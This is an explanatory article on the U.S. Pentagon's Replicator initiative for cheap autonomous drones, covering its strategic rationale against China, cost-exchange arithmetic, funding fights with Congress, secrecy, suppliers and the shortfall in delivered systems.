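# The Pentagon's Replicator Initiative and the debate over military AI autonomy

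## What Replicator was and the military reasoning behind it

Replicator was a U.S. Department of Defense initiative to give the American military several thousand cheap, autonomous drones and other uncrewed craft by August 2025. Kathleen Hicks, then the deputy secretary of defense, announced it on 28 August 2023. She wanted to deter China from starting a war in the Pacific and, if deterrence failed, to help American forces fight an opponent with more ships and missiles. By the deadline the military had received hundreds of systems, according to a former official, with thousands more on order. Much of the record remains classified. Because the systems would do part of their work without a human at the controls, Replicator also became a test case in the debate over how much autonomy a weapon should have.

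Hicks set the goal in a keynote to an industry conference in Washington. She said the military would field "attritable autonomous systems at scale of multiple thousands, in multiple domains" within 18 to 24 months, as quoted in Defence Connect's *US officials detail 'Replicator' plan for attritable autonomous systems* (2023). "Attritable" means, roughly, cheap enough to lose, and the domains are air, land, sea and space. She gave a second speech with more detail on 6 September. According to Hicks and Sherman's *Move Fast and Scale* (2026), the draft of the first speech had grown too long, so she and Aaron Sherman, her speechwriter, moved some of the Replicator material into the second. Their book is an insiders' history, very good on what the founders intended and naturally kinder than an outsider's on how the initiative went.

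In the second speech, Hicks said Replicator was not a "program of record", the Pentagon's term for an established acquisition programme with its own funding. It would create no new bureaucracy and request no new money in fiscal 2024, according to the Department of Defense's *Hicks Discusses Replicator Initiative* (2023). No one had yet chosen the systems, so Hicks offered only illustrations: solar-powered sensor pods drifting at sea, ground vehicles hauling supplies, satellites launched by the score and flocks of aircraft at every altitude. Hicks and Sherman compare this approach to the moonshot, which set the goal and the date before the hardware. As a result, companies and members of Congress heard a number and a deadline but could not find out which systems the number referred to.

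### What "attritable" means

The Air Force brought the word "attritable" into common use in the 2010s. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024) defines an attritable aircraft as uncrewed, "purpose-designed and routinely reusable", and cheap enough that a commander can tolerate putting it at risk. The commander expects to recover the aircraft but can accept losing it.

That places it in the middle of a range, which DSIAC's *Attritable Unmanned Aircraft Systems Conceptualization and Key Players* (2024) describes as running from expendable systems to crewed ones. An expendable system is one the user intends to lose. Hamilton's *Comparing the Cost-Effectiveness of Expendable Versus Reusable Small Air Vehicles* gives the example of small decoy aircraft, which American forces sent to confuse Iraq's air defences on the opening night of the 1991 Gulf War and which usually did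 not return. At the other end is the crewed fighter, which planners assume will return with its pilot.

Replicator used the word "attritable" more loosely. The Pentagon's story on the launch, which survives in MilitarySpot's *Innovation Strategy to Counter China's Military Buildup* (2023), defined attritable platforms as uncrewed and affordable enough for commanders to accept more risk, but left out the condition about routine reuse. One of Replicator's first systems was the Switchblade 600, a loitering munition, which is a drone with a warhead that circles until the operator finds a target and then dives into it. Operators can recover some loitering munitions that find nothing to hit, but a successful one destroys itself, so it is much closer to expendable under the Air Force's definition.

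The services also differ widely on how much an "attritable" system should cost. In 2020 the Air Force suggested a range of $2 million to $20 million per attritable aircraft. The Army used the same word for its Launched Effects, small drones for which it requested about $501,000 each in its fiscal 2025 budget. The Air Force's upper limit is about 40 times that figure. According to the Congressional Research Service, the House Armed Services Committee complained in 2024 that the definition "remains ambiguous" and told the services to provide dollar figures.

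The Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA) is a jet-powered drone that the Air Force is buying to fly alongside its fighters. As Air Force secretary, Frank Kendall set a goal for each one to cost about a third as much as an F-35 fighter. The Air Force ordered at least 150 in June 2026. It keeps the price classified but says it is meeting or beating that goal, which Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Selects Both General Atomics and Anduril for CCA Production* puts at under roughly $30 million each. A cheaper combat drone, Kratos's Valkyrie, sells for $6 million to $8 million without certain mission systems, according to Trevithick (2026) in *MQ-58 Valkyrie Drones Now Cost $6M-$8M Each*.

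The Valkyrie falls within the Air Force's old price range, but a CCA near $30 million does not. That price would also have exceeded the $10 million cap on attritable CCAs that the House passed in 2023, which the Air Force opposed and the final law left out. Air Force generals have also rejected the label "attritable". Major General R. Scott Jobe called it a "misconception" in 2023 and preferred "affordable mass", according to TWZ's *‘Affordable Mass’ Concept Driving Air Force’s New Advanced Drone Initiative* (2023). His reasons were that the Air Force would reuse the aircraft and that commanders, not engineers, would decide how much risk to take with them, but that is very nearly the official definition of attritable. CCAs differ from Replicator drones mostly in how many the military can afford to lose.

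Hicks's team expected Replicator to cost about $1 billion over two years. If "multiple thousands" means at least 2,000, the average system could cost roughly $500,000 at most, and less after software costs. The same $1 billion would buy about 33 CCAs at $30 million each. The Air Force now plans a fleet of at least 500 CCAs by 2032, according to Trevithick (2026), in *Fleet Of At Least 500 Collaborative Combat Aircraft By 2032*. It could accept losing a few on a dangerous mission, but not the hundreds of drones that Replicator's planners were prepared to lose.

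### The argument from mass

Hicks said China's biggest advantage was mass: "More ships. More missiles. More people." General David Berger, who led the Marine Corps until 2023, had reached the same view several years earlier. At the panel published as Brookings' *Replicator and Beyond* (2025), he gave a reason to think the gap would last: China's government can direct its factories towards a military goal at a speed that market-driven American industry struggles to match. He had also seen the American technological lead shrink, so that quality alone no longer made up for smaller numbers.

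If the United States cannot build as many warships as China, it can still try to build large numbers of cheaper systems. The Congressional Research Service's *DOD Replicator Initiative* (2026) describes the advantages the Pentagon expected from this approach. Spreading combat power over many cheap systems means that no single loss is a disaster, whereas one hit on an aircraft carrier takes out a large part of a fleet's strength. A scattered force is also harder to find and destroy, and each cheap system should force the enemy to use something more expensive to stop it.

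Drones can be useful even if some of them do no damage. General Kenneth Wilsbach, who commanded American air forces in the Pacific, said of CCAs in 2023 that filling the battlespace with targets forces the adversary to decide whether each one is worth a missile (Congressional Research Service, *U.S. Air Force Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA)*, 2025). A ship carries a limited number of missiles, and one fired at a cheap drone can't be used against the next threat.

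The cost claim is the easiest to check with figures. The cost-exchange ratio is what the defender spends to stop an attack divided by what the attacker spends to make it. (In a battle over Taiwan, American drones would be attacking Chinese ships, so China is the "defender" here even if it started the war.) Written out, with *n* interceptors fired at each drone:

ratio = (*n* × price of one interceptor) ÷ (price of one drone + cost of getting it there)

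A ratio above 1 means the defender pays more. Aditi Kumar, who helped run Replicator from the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), the Pentagon office that brings in commercial technology, told the Brookings audience that American drones of one class cost $150,000 to $200,000 and that the aim was $10,000 to $50,000. China does not publish what its interceptors cost, so the table assumes $2 million for a ship's missile, the low end of what Kumar called "multi-million dollar munitions."

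| Case | Attacker spends | Defender spends | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drone at the target price, one missile | $50,000 | $2 million | 40 |
| Drone at the current American price, one missile | $200,000 | $2 million | 10 |
| Army Launched Effects drone, one missile | $501,000 | $2 million | 4 |
| Current American drone, stopped by a $50,000 interceptor drone | $200,000 | $50,000 | 0.25 |
| Four $50,000 drones, carried by a $7 million aircraft that is lost; four missiles | $7.2 million | $8 million | 1.1 |

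The top three rows show the cost advantage behind the case for Replicator. The fourth shows that advantage reversing once the defender stops using expensive missiles. Guns and jammers would reverse it further, since a jammer already on the ship costs almost nothing to reuse. The last row matters most for the Pacific. A short-range drone has to be carried close to its target, and if the craft carrying it is expensive and does not survive, nearly all of the cost advantage is lost.

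The ratio also leaves out the value of what the drone would have hit. A captain protecting a warship worth hundreds of millions of dollars will rightly fire a $2 million missile at a $50,000 drone. The attacker gains only if the defender runs short of missiles or money before the attacker runs short of drones. That depends on production, where China is strong. Hicks and Sherman concede that the Chinese company DJI had all but cornered the market in small commercial drones and many of their parts. Kumar said adversaries were building for tens of thousands of dollars what cost American firms several times as much. The ratio favours whichever side has the cheaper drone, not the United States as such, which is one reason why Replicator's second effort, from September 2024, turned to defence against small drones.

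### The "hellscape" and the lessons of Ukraine

The best-known use for such weapons is the "hellscape", a term associated with Admiral Samuel Paparo, the head of Indo-Pacific Command. To invade Taiwan, China would have to send ships full of troops across the Taiwan Strait, which is about 80 miles wide at its narrowest, on routes that an opponent could largely predict. Paparo wanted to fill the strait with uncrewed weapons. Michael O'Hanlon, who chaired the Brookings panel, understood him to mean mostly autonomous loitering munitions.

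Replicator's military reasoning rests on denial, which means stopping the enemy from using an area of sea or air. Denial is easier than superiority, which requires a force to be able to use the area for its own purposes. It may be enough to defend Taiwan, because an invasion fails if it cannot land its troops and keep them supplied. Even a delay would give heavier American forces time to arrive. T.S. Allen, an Army officer who directed Replicator 1 at the DIU, said hardly anyone in the services sees denial as the main job, so drones end up as an addition to the existing force. He thought that neither the services nor the advocates of denial had proved their case.

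The hellscape plan covers only the strait and one kind of war. By O'Hanlon's account, Paparo himself warned against treating short-range drones as the answer to everything, since his theatre measures some 8,000 miles by 8,000 and sinking ships in the strait is one task among many.

Much of the confidence behind Replicator came from Ukraine, which had used cheap drones to hold off a larger army. Outside estimates of Ukraine's drone use ran as high as 10,000 a month, according to the Congressional Research Service. The small first-person-view drones that Ukrainian pilots steer through a video link cost about $1,000 each. Allen had worked on Ukrainian issues before he joined Replicator, and he was frustrated that American units had almost no modern drones and that the Pentagon took months or years to update drone software when Ukraine could do it in days or weeks.

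So the war in Ukraine shows that large numbers of cheap drones can deny ground, air and some water to a stronger enemy, and that the side that adapts faster gains an advantage. Berger thought the speed of adaptation was a more important lesson than any particular machine. The war does not show that drones can replace everything else. In a December 2024 speech at RUSI, a London defence institute, Hicks pointed out that Ukraine's small drones were correcting the fire of ordinary artillery, and that armies needed large numbers of both drones and shells.

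Distance is the harder problem. Most of Ukraine's drones take off a short drive from the front, and crews can bring up more by van. Guam, the nearest American territory to Taiwan, is about 1,700 miles from it across open ocean. Berger called the Ukrainian problem "a subset" of what American forces must prepare for, since the United States has to plan for many possible wars while Ukraine is trying to survive one. The comparison with Ukraine holds best for drones already on Taiwan or on nearby ships and islands when the fighting starts. The war in Ukraine provides very little evidence about drones that would have to cross the Pacific first.

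### Precise mass and its critics

Michael Horowitz, a political scientist who was a deputy assistant secretary of defense when Hicks was planning Replicator, calls the wider change "precise mass". For decades militaries had to choose between many inaccurate weapons and a few accurate, expensive ones. Commercial sensors, chips and navigation have made accuracy cheap, so a military can now have many accurate weapons. Hicks and Sherman say Horowitz's advice was especially influential in deciding whether the goal was feasible, and that the team's technical analysis shaped the formula "multiple thousands in multiple domains". They deny that Hicks ever thought precise mass alone would be enough to defeat China. In the launch speech she said America still benefits from platforms that are "large, exquisite, expensive, and few".

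Range is the most serious objection. The Congressional Research Service asks whether Replicator's systems can operate at the distances Indo-Pacific Command needs, and in the region's weather. Defenders answer that the drones can launch from ships, aircraft or nearby islands, and that the initiative also supported longer-range projects. Allen mentioned the Air Force's Enterprise Test Vehicle, which aims to lower the cost of long-range strike. Both answers are reasonable, but both cost money. A longer-range drone needs more fuel and a bigger airframe, which make it less attritable, and launching a drone from a ship puts the ship at risk. The Air Force faced a similar trade-off between survivability and attritability with its Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCAs). It moved towards larger and tougher CCAs because it judged that purely expendable aircraft would probably not survive modern air defences,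 according to Army Recognition's *US Air Force to purchase 150 Collaborative Combat Aircraft by 2031*.

Payload is a similar problem, since a small drone carries a small warhead and a large ship can absorb a lot of damage. The usual reply is that precision can make up for a small warhead. Allen expected that within two years cheap drones would almost always be able to hit a tank's track instead of its thick armour. The equivalent target on a warship would be its radar, and a ship without radar is much easier to attack, even if it is still afloat. That argues for using drones alongside heavy anti-ship missiles, but some observers feared, fairly, that Replicator would draw funds away from those missiles.

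Jamming cuts the radio link between a drone and its pilot. Allen said that by 2025 most first-person-view drones in Ukraine were controlled through wires, which are immune to radio jamming but of little use across an ocean. The alternative is to let the drone find its own way and perhaps its own target, which leads to the dispute over autonomous weapons. Allen estimated that a chip able to pick out a tank's weak point would double the cost of a $1,000 drone, though he expected chips to get cheaper quickly. Coordinating many drones is harder still. Kumar said that the technology becomes markedly more complex when more than about 30 systems work together, and in August 2025 she did not think the military could do this yet.

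Berger worried more about logistics. American forces were "way behind" in using robots for supply, he said, and good weapons don't help a force that has run out of them. Batteries are a particular weakness because they determine how long a drone can loiter and how long it can wait before launch, and Allen said that almost all the critical minerals involved are processed in China and Malaysia. Given these supply concerns, the initiative looks small. At Ukraine's 2023 rate of 10,000 a month, a stock of 3,000 drones would last nine days. The comparison is crude, since many of Replicator's systems were larger than Ukraine's. But Kumar herself said that the quantities were too small to seriously strain American supply chains, and that spending on autonomous systems should be many times higher. She defended Replicator on the grounds that it got an industry started, which in effect accepts the objection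 about stocks.

### The Third Offset and Hicks's reforms

Both the fear of Chinese numbers and the interest in robots predated 2023. In the 1950s the United States relied on nuclear weapons to offset the Soviet Union's larger armies, and from the 1970s it relied on stealth and precision-guided weapons. In 2014 Defense Secretary Chuck Hagel called for a third offset, which his deputy, Robert Work, built around autonomy, artificial intelligence and teams of humans and machines. *Low Cost Attritable Aircraft Technology Program* (Lewis, 2026) recounts that the Air Force Research Laboratory started its low-cost attritable aircraft programme after a senior official told it in 2014 to "go build something". Replicator used the Third Offset's technology but put more emphasis on quantity. The earlier offsets had used better weapons to counter larger forces, while Hicks also promised "mass of our own".

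Since 2014, new technology had mostly failed at the step from prototype to production, which Pentagon officials call a "valley of death". Hicks had worked on this problem since taking office in 2021. She set up an Innovation Steering Group, which identified more than 40 barriers to new technology. A fund for joint experiments paid for tests of 23 projects in its first round, and nine of them moved on to the services. Another team cleared obstacles for selected programmes, which Hicks and Sherman estimate brought them into use two to four years sooner. In April 2023 Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin appointed Doug Beck, an Apple executive, to run the DIU and had Beck report directly to him.

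Replicator grew out of this work and did not initially involve drones. In June 2023 Joy Shanaberger, Hicks's adviser on innovation, proposed that the department's leaders stop trying to fix processes one at a time and instead deliver one ambitious capability quickly, so that the habits would spread. She first called the plan a "Trojan Horse", and the team later called it "The Thing". Uncrewed systems were chosen later as the capability to deliver. Hicks thought the services had neglected them for years, and she remembered how the Navy had turned a planned carrier-based strike drone into a refuelling tanker. Indo-Pacific Command was already asking for uncrewed systems. The name Replicator referred to copying both the machines and the method. For the method to spread, Hicks was relying on the Pentagon to deliver the machines within two years, using money and authority it already had.

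## How systems were chosen, paid for and overseen

Replicator had no purchasing office of its own. The Army, Navy, Air Force and Marine Corps bought the systems through their usual acquisition offices, and Hicks's team decided which purchases to speed up or enlarge. Many people in the defence business found this confusing. In November 2023 a reporter told Hicks he kept waiting for a request for proposals, as he would with any other weapons programme. She answered that suitable projects were already in the 2023 budget or the 2024 request and her teams were looking for those "ripe for intervention", according to the Department of Defense's *Deputy Secretary of Defense Kathleen Hicks Media Round Table*.

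### From nomination to purchase

Suppose the Army was already buying a small armed drone, but only in modest numbers. To join Replicator, the drone first needed a sponsor. Nominating systems was mainly the services' job, though the combatant commands, which run American operations in each region, also put names forward. At the steering group's first meeting, on 28 September 2023, several commands offered lists of systems they had already tried out. (Hicks and Sherman date the meeting to 2025, which is a slip.)

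Hicks wanted systems that were nearly ready but had stalled, because a drone still in the laboratory would take too long. She also told reporters that her team would not intervene in a programme that was already going well, even if it was attritable and autonomous. This matters for judging the results because Replicator's thousands of systems were supposed to be ones the military would otherwise have received later or in smaller numbers.

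Next, someone had to confirm that the drone met a military need. Normally a combatant command, the Joint Staff and a service each check this in turn and pass a memo along. Replicator's staff instead put all three on a secure call. Meanwhile, other staff looked at how many drones the manufacturer could make, how many it could make with investment, what each would probably cost, and whether the Army could order them under an existing contract. Budget officials worked out how much more money was needed and where to find it.

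The candidate then went to the Deputy's Innovation Steering Group, which met every quarter. Hicks chaired it with Admiral Christopher Grady, the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Grady could resolve disputes about military requirements, while Hicks could direct money and remove policy obstacles. Hicks approved the first batch in December 2023 and sent other candidates back for more work. Some of those returned in the second batch, which she approved in the summer of 2024. After approval, the Army itself would buy the drone and train its units to use it.

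These steps can take one to two years when offices do them one after another. Replicator's staff had less than three months between the first two steering-group meetings, so they ran as many steps as possible at once, which takes only about as long as the slowest step. The drawback is that if the factory turns out to be unable to expand, the work on requirements and money is wasted. Hicks insisted that this was different from "concurrency", the Pentagon's word for starting to build a weapon before finishing its design. The distinction is fair for mature drones, but weaker for the software in the second batch that was meant to let different drones work together, because that technology was still developing.

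The DIU, which Hicks called the "engine room", coordinated this. Its director, Doug Beck, chaired a working group that met about once a month to deal with problems between the quarterly meetings. Smaller teams met daily or weekly, and Hicks received a written update every week. But the DIU could not make a service buy anything. Hicks and Sherman had studied an earlier task force that Defense Secretary Robert Gates used to push surveillance drones to Iraq and Afghanistan. The task force got results, but they thought running it centrally had done little to change the services' own habits.

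They also describe a department in which many offices could block a programme but none could approve one alone. The steering group brought those offices together with two people who could overrule most of them. Before the launch, Hicks asked the services and commands to agree to the group's charter, but left out the name Replicator and the choice of attritable drones. Service leaders therefore approved the process before most of them knew its first use. Hicks wanted to stop anyone from weakening the idea, and she accepted that this would bring complaints. At the first meeting, some leaders still asked for more market research, and one wanted a definition of "attritable" that would not threaten other plans. For Replicator 2, Hicks telephoned each service secretary before the launch.

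### Finding a billion dollars

Hicks's team expected to need about $500 million in the first year and another $500 million in fiscal 2025. The first $500 million had to come from money Congress had already given the Pentagon or was about to give it. Moving money from one purpose to another, called reprogramming, needs Congress's approval above a set amount.

| Source | Amount | Status of the figure | What happened |
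|---|---|---|---|
| Reprogramming request, fiscal 2023 money | $300 million | Reported | Appropriators moved the money offered for Replicator through the 2024 act instead |
| Fiscal 2024 appropriation | More than $200 million | Official | Enacted in March 2024, six months late |
| Fiscal 2025 request | $500 million | Official | Congress passed no regular appropriation |

The first two amounts add up to the roughly $500 million that the Pentagon announced for fiscal 2024, as reported by The Washington Times (2024). The Congressional Research Service also treats them as separate sums. But Hicks and Sherman write that Senate appropriators cancelled the accounts the Pentagon had offered to draw on and put that money into the 2024 act, without waiting for four committees to review the request. If so, the $200 million may include some of the $300 million. They add that the published figure was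 deliberately lower than the real one. Congress also left the individual budget lines unnamed, they write, because naming them would have revealed what kinds of drone the Pentagon was buying, so the first-year total rests on the Pentagon's own statements.

The $1 billion may also leave out part of the cost. Hicks required the sponsors of second-batch systems to find their own funding, except for shared software, and the DIU paid for the first stage of almost all of those purchases. The DIU had much more money by then, as House appropriators had proposed a $1 billion fund for it to manage and the final 2024 act gave it $983 million. Hicks had avoided counting on that money in public, partly because the president had not requested it and partly because the Senate disliked such funds.

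Late budgets disrupted the plan from the beginning. Congress had not passed a defence budget when fiscal 2024 started in October 2023. Instead it passed continuing resolutions, stopgap laws that mostly freeze each budget line at the previous year's level. That is awkward for any programme, especially one meant to buy more of something. Hicks chose the first systems in December, but at the end of January she was still days away from sending Congress a spending plan, according to Defense Daily's *DoD To Submit Replicator Spending Plan To Congress In Coming Days* (2024). When Congress passed the appropriation in March, nearly seven of Replicator's 24 months had gone.

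Funding went worse in fiscal 2025. The Pentagon had included Replicator in its regular budget request, but Congress funded the whole year through a continuing resolution. A separate law in July 2025 included a matching $500 million, only weeks before the deadline.

Hicks estimated that the Pentagon had lost about four years of modernisation over 11 years to continuing resolutions. Auditors agreed that the resolutions delayed new capabilities but found that the department did not track the actual effects, according to the DoD Office of Inspector General's *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2026). Without that tracking, the Pentagon cannot confirm her estimate, though it may be right.

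One of the founders' own figures is wrong. Hicks and Sherman write that Hicks publicly put Replicator's cost at "about 0.5 percent of the Defense budget". The Pentagon's budget was then about $850 billion a year, so Replicator's $500 million was about 0.06 percent of it. Half a percent would have been more than $4 billion. A misplaced decimal point may explain the error. The correct figure strengthens Hicks's argument that Replicator was a cheap experiment, but it also supports people working on the initiative who told Robertson (2025), in *The Pentagon's 'Replicator' drone bonanza faces an uncertain future*, that it most needed to be bigger.

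### The dispute with Congress

A month before Replicator's launch, Senate appropriators wrote in a report on the 2024 defence bill that a blanket power to start new programmes outside the yearly budget would undermine Congress's constitutional control of spending. They also argued that the Pentagon didn't need this power, because they usually approved mid-year requests for new programmes and the department had not made full use of its existing reprogramming powers. Hicks responded by asking for no new power, working through existing budget lines and leaving the buying to the services. The appropriators' help with the 2024 money suggests that this approach worked, at least with them.

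Some outside experts wanted Congress to go further and provide money that did not expire with the fiscal year. That would have protected Replicator from late budgets, but appropriators would have lost some of the yearly control they were defending.

Mike Gallagher, a Republican congressman and former Marine, worried instead about munitions funding, which he had seen the Pentagon cut before. At a House hearing he chaired on 19 October 2023, he warned the Pentagon not to pay for drones by cutting long-range anti-ship missiles. Hicks replied that she had never considered such a trade and that the money would come from "clean sources", meaning lower-priority accounts that were spending too slowly to use all their funds. After a classified briefing, Gallagher said Replicator was "moving in the right direction". His change of tone is some evidence in the programme's favour, since he had seen more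 than the public has, but outsiders cannot check which programmes lost money.

At the same hearing, Bill Greenwalt, a military analyst, testified that the Pentagon's acquisition system was "simply not capable of acting on the proposed timelines", except in very limited circumstances and outside the normal budgeting rules. He was too pessimistic about selecting systems, which took less than four months from launch and stayed within existing authority. But he was largely right about the money, since the first year's funding needed an unusual arrangement with the appropriators and the second year's did not arrive through the regular budget.

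The longest-running complaint was secrecy. Hicks wanted China to know what the United States intended but not which systems it was buying, and she told reporters in November 2023 that she might never announce the choices. The DIU usually works with unclassified commercial technology and had no authority to classify information, so another office had to write Replicator's secrecy rules, which it finished only in the spring of 2024. The Pentagon also checked suppliers' defences against hackers before naming them. As a result, five months passed between the approval of the first systems and their announcement in May 2024. Start-ups disliked the secrecy because they needed to show investors that they had customers, and the DIU also wanted to publish more.

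Some members of Congress also said they had struggled to get information, according to the Congressional Research Service. It warned that a lack of detail "either in the classified or unclassified realms" could raise doubts about whether the Pentagon had properly analysed costs and capabilities. Hicks and Sherman reply that officials gave several dozen briefings to members, committees and staff. Both accounts could be true if the briefings reached only some members, or included little about how commanders would use the drones. When the deadline passed, the Pentagon was still saying little about what it had delivered, DefenseScoop (2025) reported.

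Hicks's case for secrecy is strong for the names and numbers of particular weapons, but much weaker for the total cost, which she withheld until March 2024. China would have learned very little from that figure. Hicks and Sherman now accept that disclosing the total and the funding strategy earlier might have prevented some of the criticism.

In July 2024 the Pentagon's inspector general announced an evaluation of how well the services and the DIU had chosen the first batch of systems to meet Indo-Pacific Command's needs. The Congressional Research Service still called the evaluation "ongoing" in January 2026, months after the inspector general had finished it. The entry for the DoD Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of the Replicator 1.1 Initiative's Selected All-Domain, Attritable Autonomous Systems* (2025), dated 2 September 2025, says the report is classified and no redacted version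 is available.

The public knows only that the report contained one recommendation. The inspector general did not list it among the reports still awaiting a management decision at the end of that month, so the Pentagon had apparently decided how to respond. One recommendation is not necessarily a good result, since it could concern a minor procedure or a basic flaw in the selection.

### Suppliers and Chinese parts

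In November 2024 the Pentagon gave its fullest account of who was building Replicator. It had considered more than 500 companies and made awards to more than 30, which used over 50 major subcontractors. Three-quarters of the companies with awards were "non-traditional" contractors, which in procurement law roughly means firms that have not recently worked under the government's full cost-accounting rules. The label can therefore cover a large, well-funded company as well as a start-up. The three-quarters figure is a share of companies, not dollars, so it would be the same even if a few big suppliers received most of the money.

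Companies disagreed about how well the Pentagon treated them. In December 2023 at least three executives who had met Hicks in California complained anonymously to Politico, whose headline called the plans "disorganized and confusing". Christian Brose, an executive at the drone maker Anduril, publicly told the critics to help or keep quiet. Anduril later became a Replicator supplier, but Brose had some criticism too. In January 2025 he told Robertson he hoped Hicks's successors would deliver "the real scale".

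All these firms competed with DJI, which held about 90 percent of consumer drone sales. Robertson partly blamed the Pentagon for the small American supply, because it was a picky customer and often took more than ten years to get equipment to soldiers after signing a contract.

The defence authorisation act for fiscal 2020 had already barred the Pentagon from buying drones made in China, or drones with Chinese flight controllers, radios, cameras and certain other components. The DIU had also set up the Blue UAS (uncrewed aircraft system) list, a catalogue of commercial drones that it had checked against this ban and for cybersecurity. Military units could buy a listed drone without repeating the checks.

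The list worked well for the parts most likely to leak data or let an outsider interfere with the drone, but less well for the rest of the supply chain. The ban did not apply to boats, and it did not name motors or batteries, so an approved drone could still depend on China for both. Hicks hoped that steady orders would persuade American firms to make such parts, but Replicator's orders were probably too small for that.

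### The founders' five lessons

Hicks and Sherman draw five lessons for future reformers: set ambitious but realistic goals, give people a reason to support the change, lead from the top, stay involved while others carry out the plan, and communicate well. The advice is sensible but would fit almost any project its founders considered a success. These founders also left office in January 2025, seven months before the deadline.

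The claim about realistic goals is the most doubtful. The paper says Replicator was meant to work without special funding but "did assume a regular process" in Congress. It also calculates that the Pentagon had spent a total of nearly five years under continuing resolutions since 2011. By that count, a plan that depended on punctual budgets was optimistic. Beck told an audience in May 2024 that the obstacle to speed was "all about culture" and not money. Culture may explain why buying drones normally takes so long, but it did not delay the 2024 appropriation.

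There is better evidence that leadership from the top mattered. Senior officials told Robertson that Replicator was on schedule largely because of Hicks, who sat in on all the major meetings and read every article about it. Her close involvement also made the method hard to repeat. When a reporter asked in 2023 how it would survive a change of leaders, Hicks said that leadership would always matter and that the right incentives would otherwise sustain it. The second batch gives some support to her point about incentives, because sponsors kept proposing systems even after she told them to find the money themselves.

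Supporters now argue that Replicator's main achievement was to change how the Pentagon buys weapons, even though it appears to have missed its delivery target, The Washington Times (2025) reported. That may prove true, but there is no agreed way to measure it. In November 2023, Hicks had proposed a simpler test, which was whether the promised number of systems arrived on time.

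## What was bought, what was delivered and what replaced it

Based on the public evidence, Replicator did not pass Hicks's test. Hundreds of systems did arrive, but how much they matter depends on what they were, and the Pentagon has named only some of them.

### The known systems

| System | Function | Main user | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switchblade 600 (AeroVironment) | Loitering munition | Army | Official |
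| Altius-600 (Anduril) | Loitering munition | Marine Corps | Official |
| Ghost-X (Anduril) | Small reconnaissance drone | Army | Official |
| C-100 (Performance Drone Works, or PDW) | Small reconnaissance drone | Army | Official |
| Enterprise Test Vehicle (four competing makers) | Prototype for cheap long-range strike | Air Force | Official |
| Uncrewed boats | Not disclosed | Navy | Officially confirmed, details classified |
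| Dive-LD (Anduril) | Uncrewed submarine | Not disclosed | Reported |

Most of the official entries come from the U.S. Department of Defense's *Deputy Secretary of Defense Kathleen Hicks Announces Additional Replicator All-Domain Attritable Autonomous* (2024), which gave no ranges, prices or quantities. The closest public price estimate is Kumar's figure of $150,000 to $200,000 for one class of American drone, but she did not say which Replicator systems it covered. She recalled that AeroVironment was still making the Switchblade 600 "in the single digits" when the team chose it, and such low production keeps prices high.

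Most of the named aircraft are short-range. AeroVironment advertises about 25 miles for the Switchblade 600, less than a third of the width of the Taiwan Strait at its narrowest. Anduril advertises about 275 miles for the Altius-600, though a warhead may shorten that. An Altius launched from Taiwan could cross the strait, but one launched from Guam would cover only about a sixth of the distance to Taiwan. The two reconnaissance drones are for Army companies, units of about a hundred soldiers, to scout nearby ground. Ryan Gury, PDW's chief executive, told The Washington Times (2025) that a soldier in a foxhole can hit a target 20 miles away with a small drone. That is a huge change for infantry, but 20 miles is a very short distance in the Pacific.

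The public knows least about the systems best suited to the Pacific. The second batch included classified maritime craft, classified "low-cost long-range strike capabilities" and the Enterprise Test Vehicle, which was still in prototype in November 2024. The public list therefore probably makes Replicator's purchases look more like the weapons used in Ukraine than they were.

Allen thinks Replicator's work at sea will prove the most important. The Navy already wanted uncrewed boats, he told the Brookings audience, and Replicator gave it a mandate to buy them differently. The DIU's faster commercial contracts let the Navy hire newer companies for both the boats and the software that coordinates them. Allen expects the Navy to have "probably the largest" fleet of uncrewed surface vessels in the world by the late 2020s. He helped run the effort, and his forecast is hard to check because the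 details are classified.

### The software

Kumar admitted that she thought mainly about hardware when Hicks announced "multiple thousands". She came to see software as the harder problem, because a commander can do little with thousands of drones that each need separate instructions. In November 2024 the DIU chose seven companies to work on the software.

Part of the work was on communications that survive jamming. When the enemy blocks one radio link, the network has to reroute, perhaps through a different frequency, a satellite or a neighbouring drone. The rest was on collaborative autonomy, software that lets several uncrewed systems divide a task among themselves and coordinate as they carry it out.

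If a commander sends 20 drones to look for landing ships and a person steers each one, the commander needs 20 operators, and two drones may dive at the same ship while another gets through. With collaborative autonomy, the drones split up the search area, share what they find and spread themselves across the targets. If the enemy shoots one down, another takes over its part of the search. The drones must exchange at least some messages to do this, so a poor network limits what the teaming software can do.

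The Pentagon wanted software that could coordinate "hundreds or thousands" of craft, though by Kumar's account the technology becomes much harder at about 30. Before developers could start on the autonomy, the team spent about six months gathering test results and other data scattered across Pentagon offices. Trials of increasing difficulty followed. "They're blowing up some boats," Kumar said in August 2025, meaning it as a sign of healthy risk-taking.

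She also asked who would maintain the software that the services shared, which Replicator did not settle. The services bought the drones, but software that connects an Army drone to a Navy boat belongs to neither service. This was a weakness in Hicks's decision to leave the buying to the services, which worked better for machines than for anything they had to share.

### Delivered, contracted and usable

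The figure of "hundreds" has fewer independent sources than it appears to. Allen gave it at Brookings in August 2025. The Congressional Research Service attributes it to "one former defense official" and links to the same Brookings event, and The Washington Times quoted the Congressional Research Service. DefenseScoop's *DOD touts ‘successful transition’ for Replicator initiative* also cites several current and former officials who suggested a similar number, but the Pentagon would not confirm it. Hegseth, who became defense secretary in January 2025, has claimed "enormous strides". Hicks and Sherman say they do not know the final count.

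Still, Allen is a good source on this point because he ran the effort, was proud of it, and had no reason to understate the total. His count stops when he left in early summer, a month or two before the deadline, so the August total was probably somewhat higher. No official has publicly said that it reached the thousands.

Allen also said that thousands more drones were on contract and still "rolling off the assembly line", which he counted as a win. The orders helped the manufacturers and may have helped the military later, but Hicks had promised fielded systems, and drones still on order cannot deter anyone in the way she intended.

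Allen described an Army brigade commander who had no modern drones when he took over. Replicator supplied him with Switchblade 600s, Ghost-Xs and C-100s, which were among his most lethal weapons in exercises, but his staff spent about an hour going through everything that still needed fixing. Allen thought ground forces needed roughly ten times what Replicator had delivered. The best-documented use of Replicator's drones is by infantry on land, although soldiers of the 25th Infantry Division, who would fight in the Pacific, have trained with the Switchblade 600 in Hawaii.

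### Why it fell short

The short schedule explains much of the result. Because the first-year money came late, the Pentagon had 17 months to sign contracts, build drones and train units, and Hicks announced the second batch only nine months before the deadline. Some defence industry sources told The Washington Times that the Pentagon's buying process made it difficult, if not impossible, to get from contract to delivery in time.

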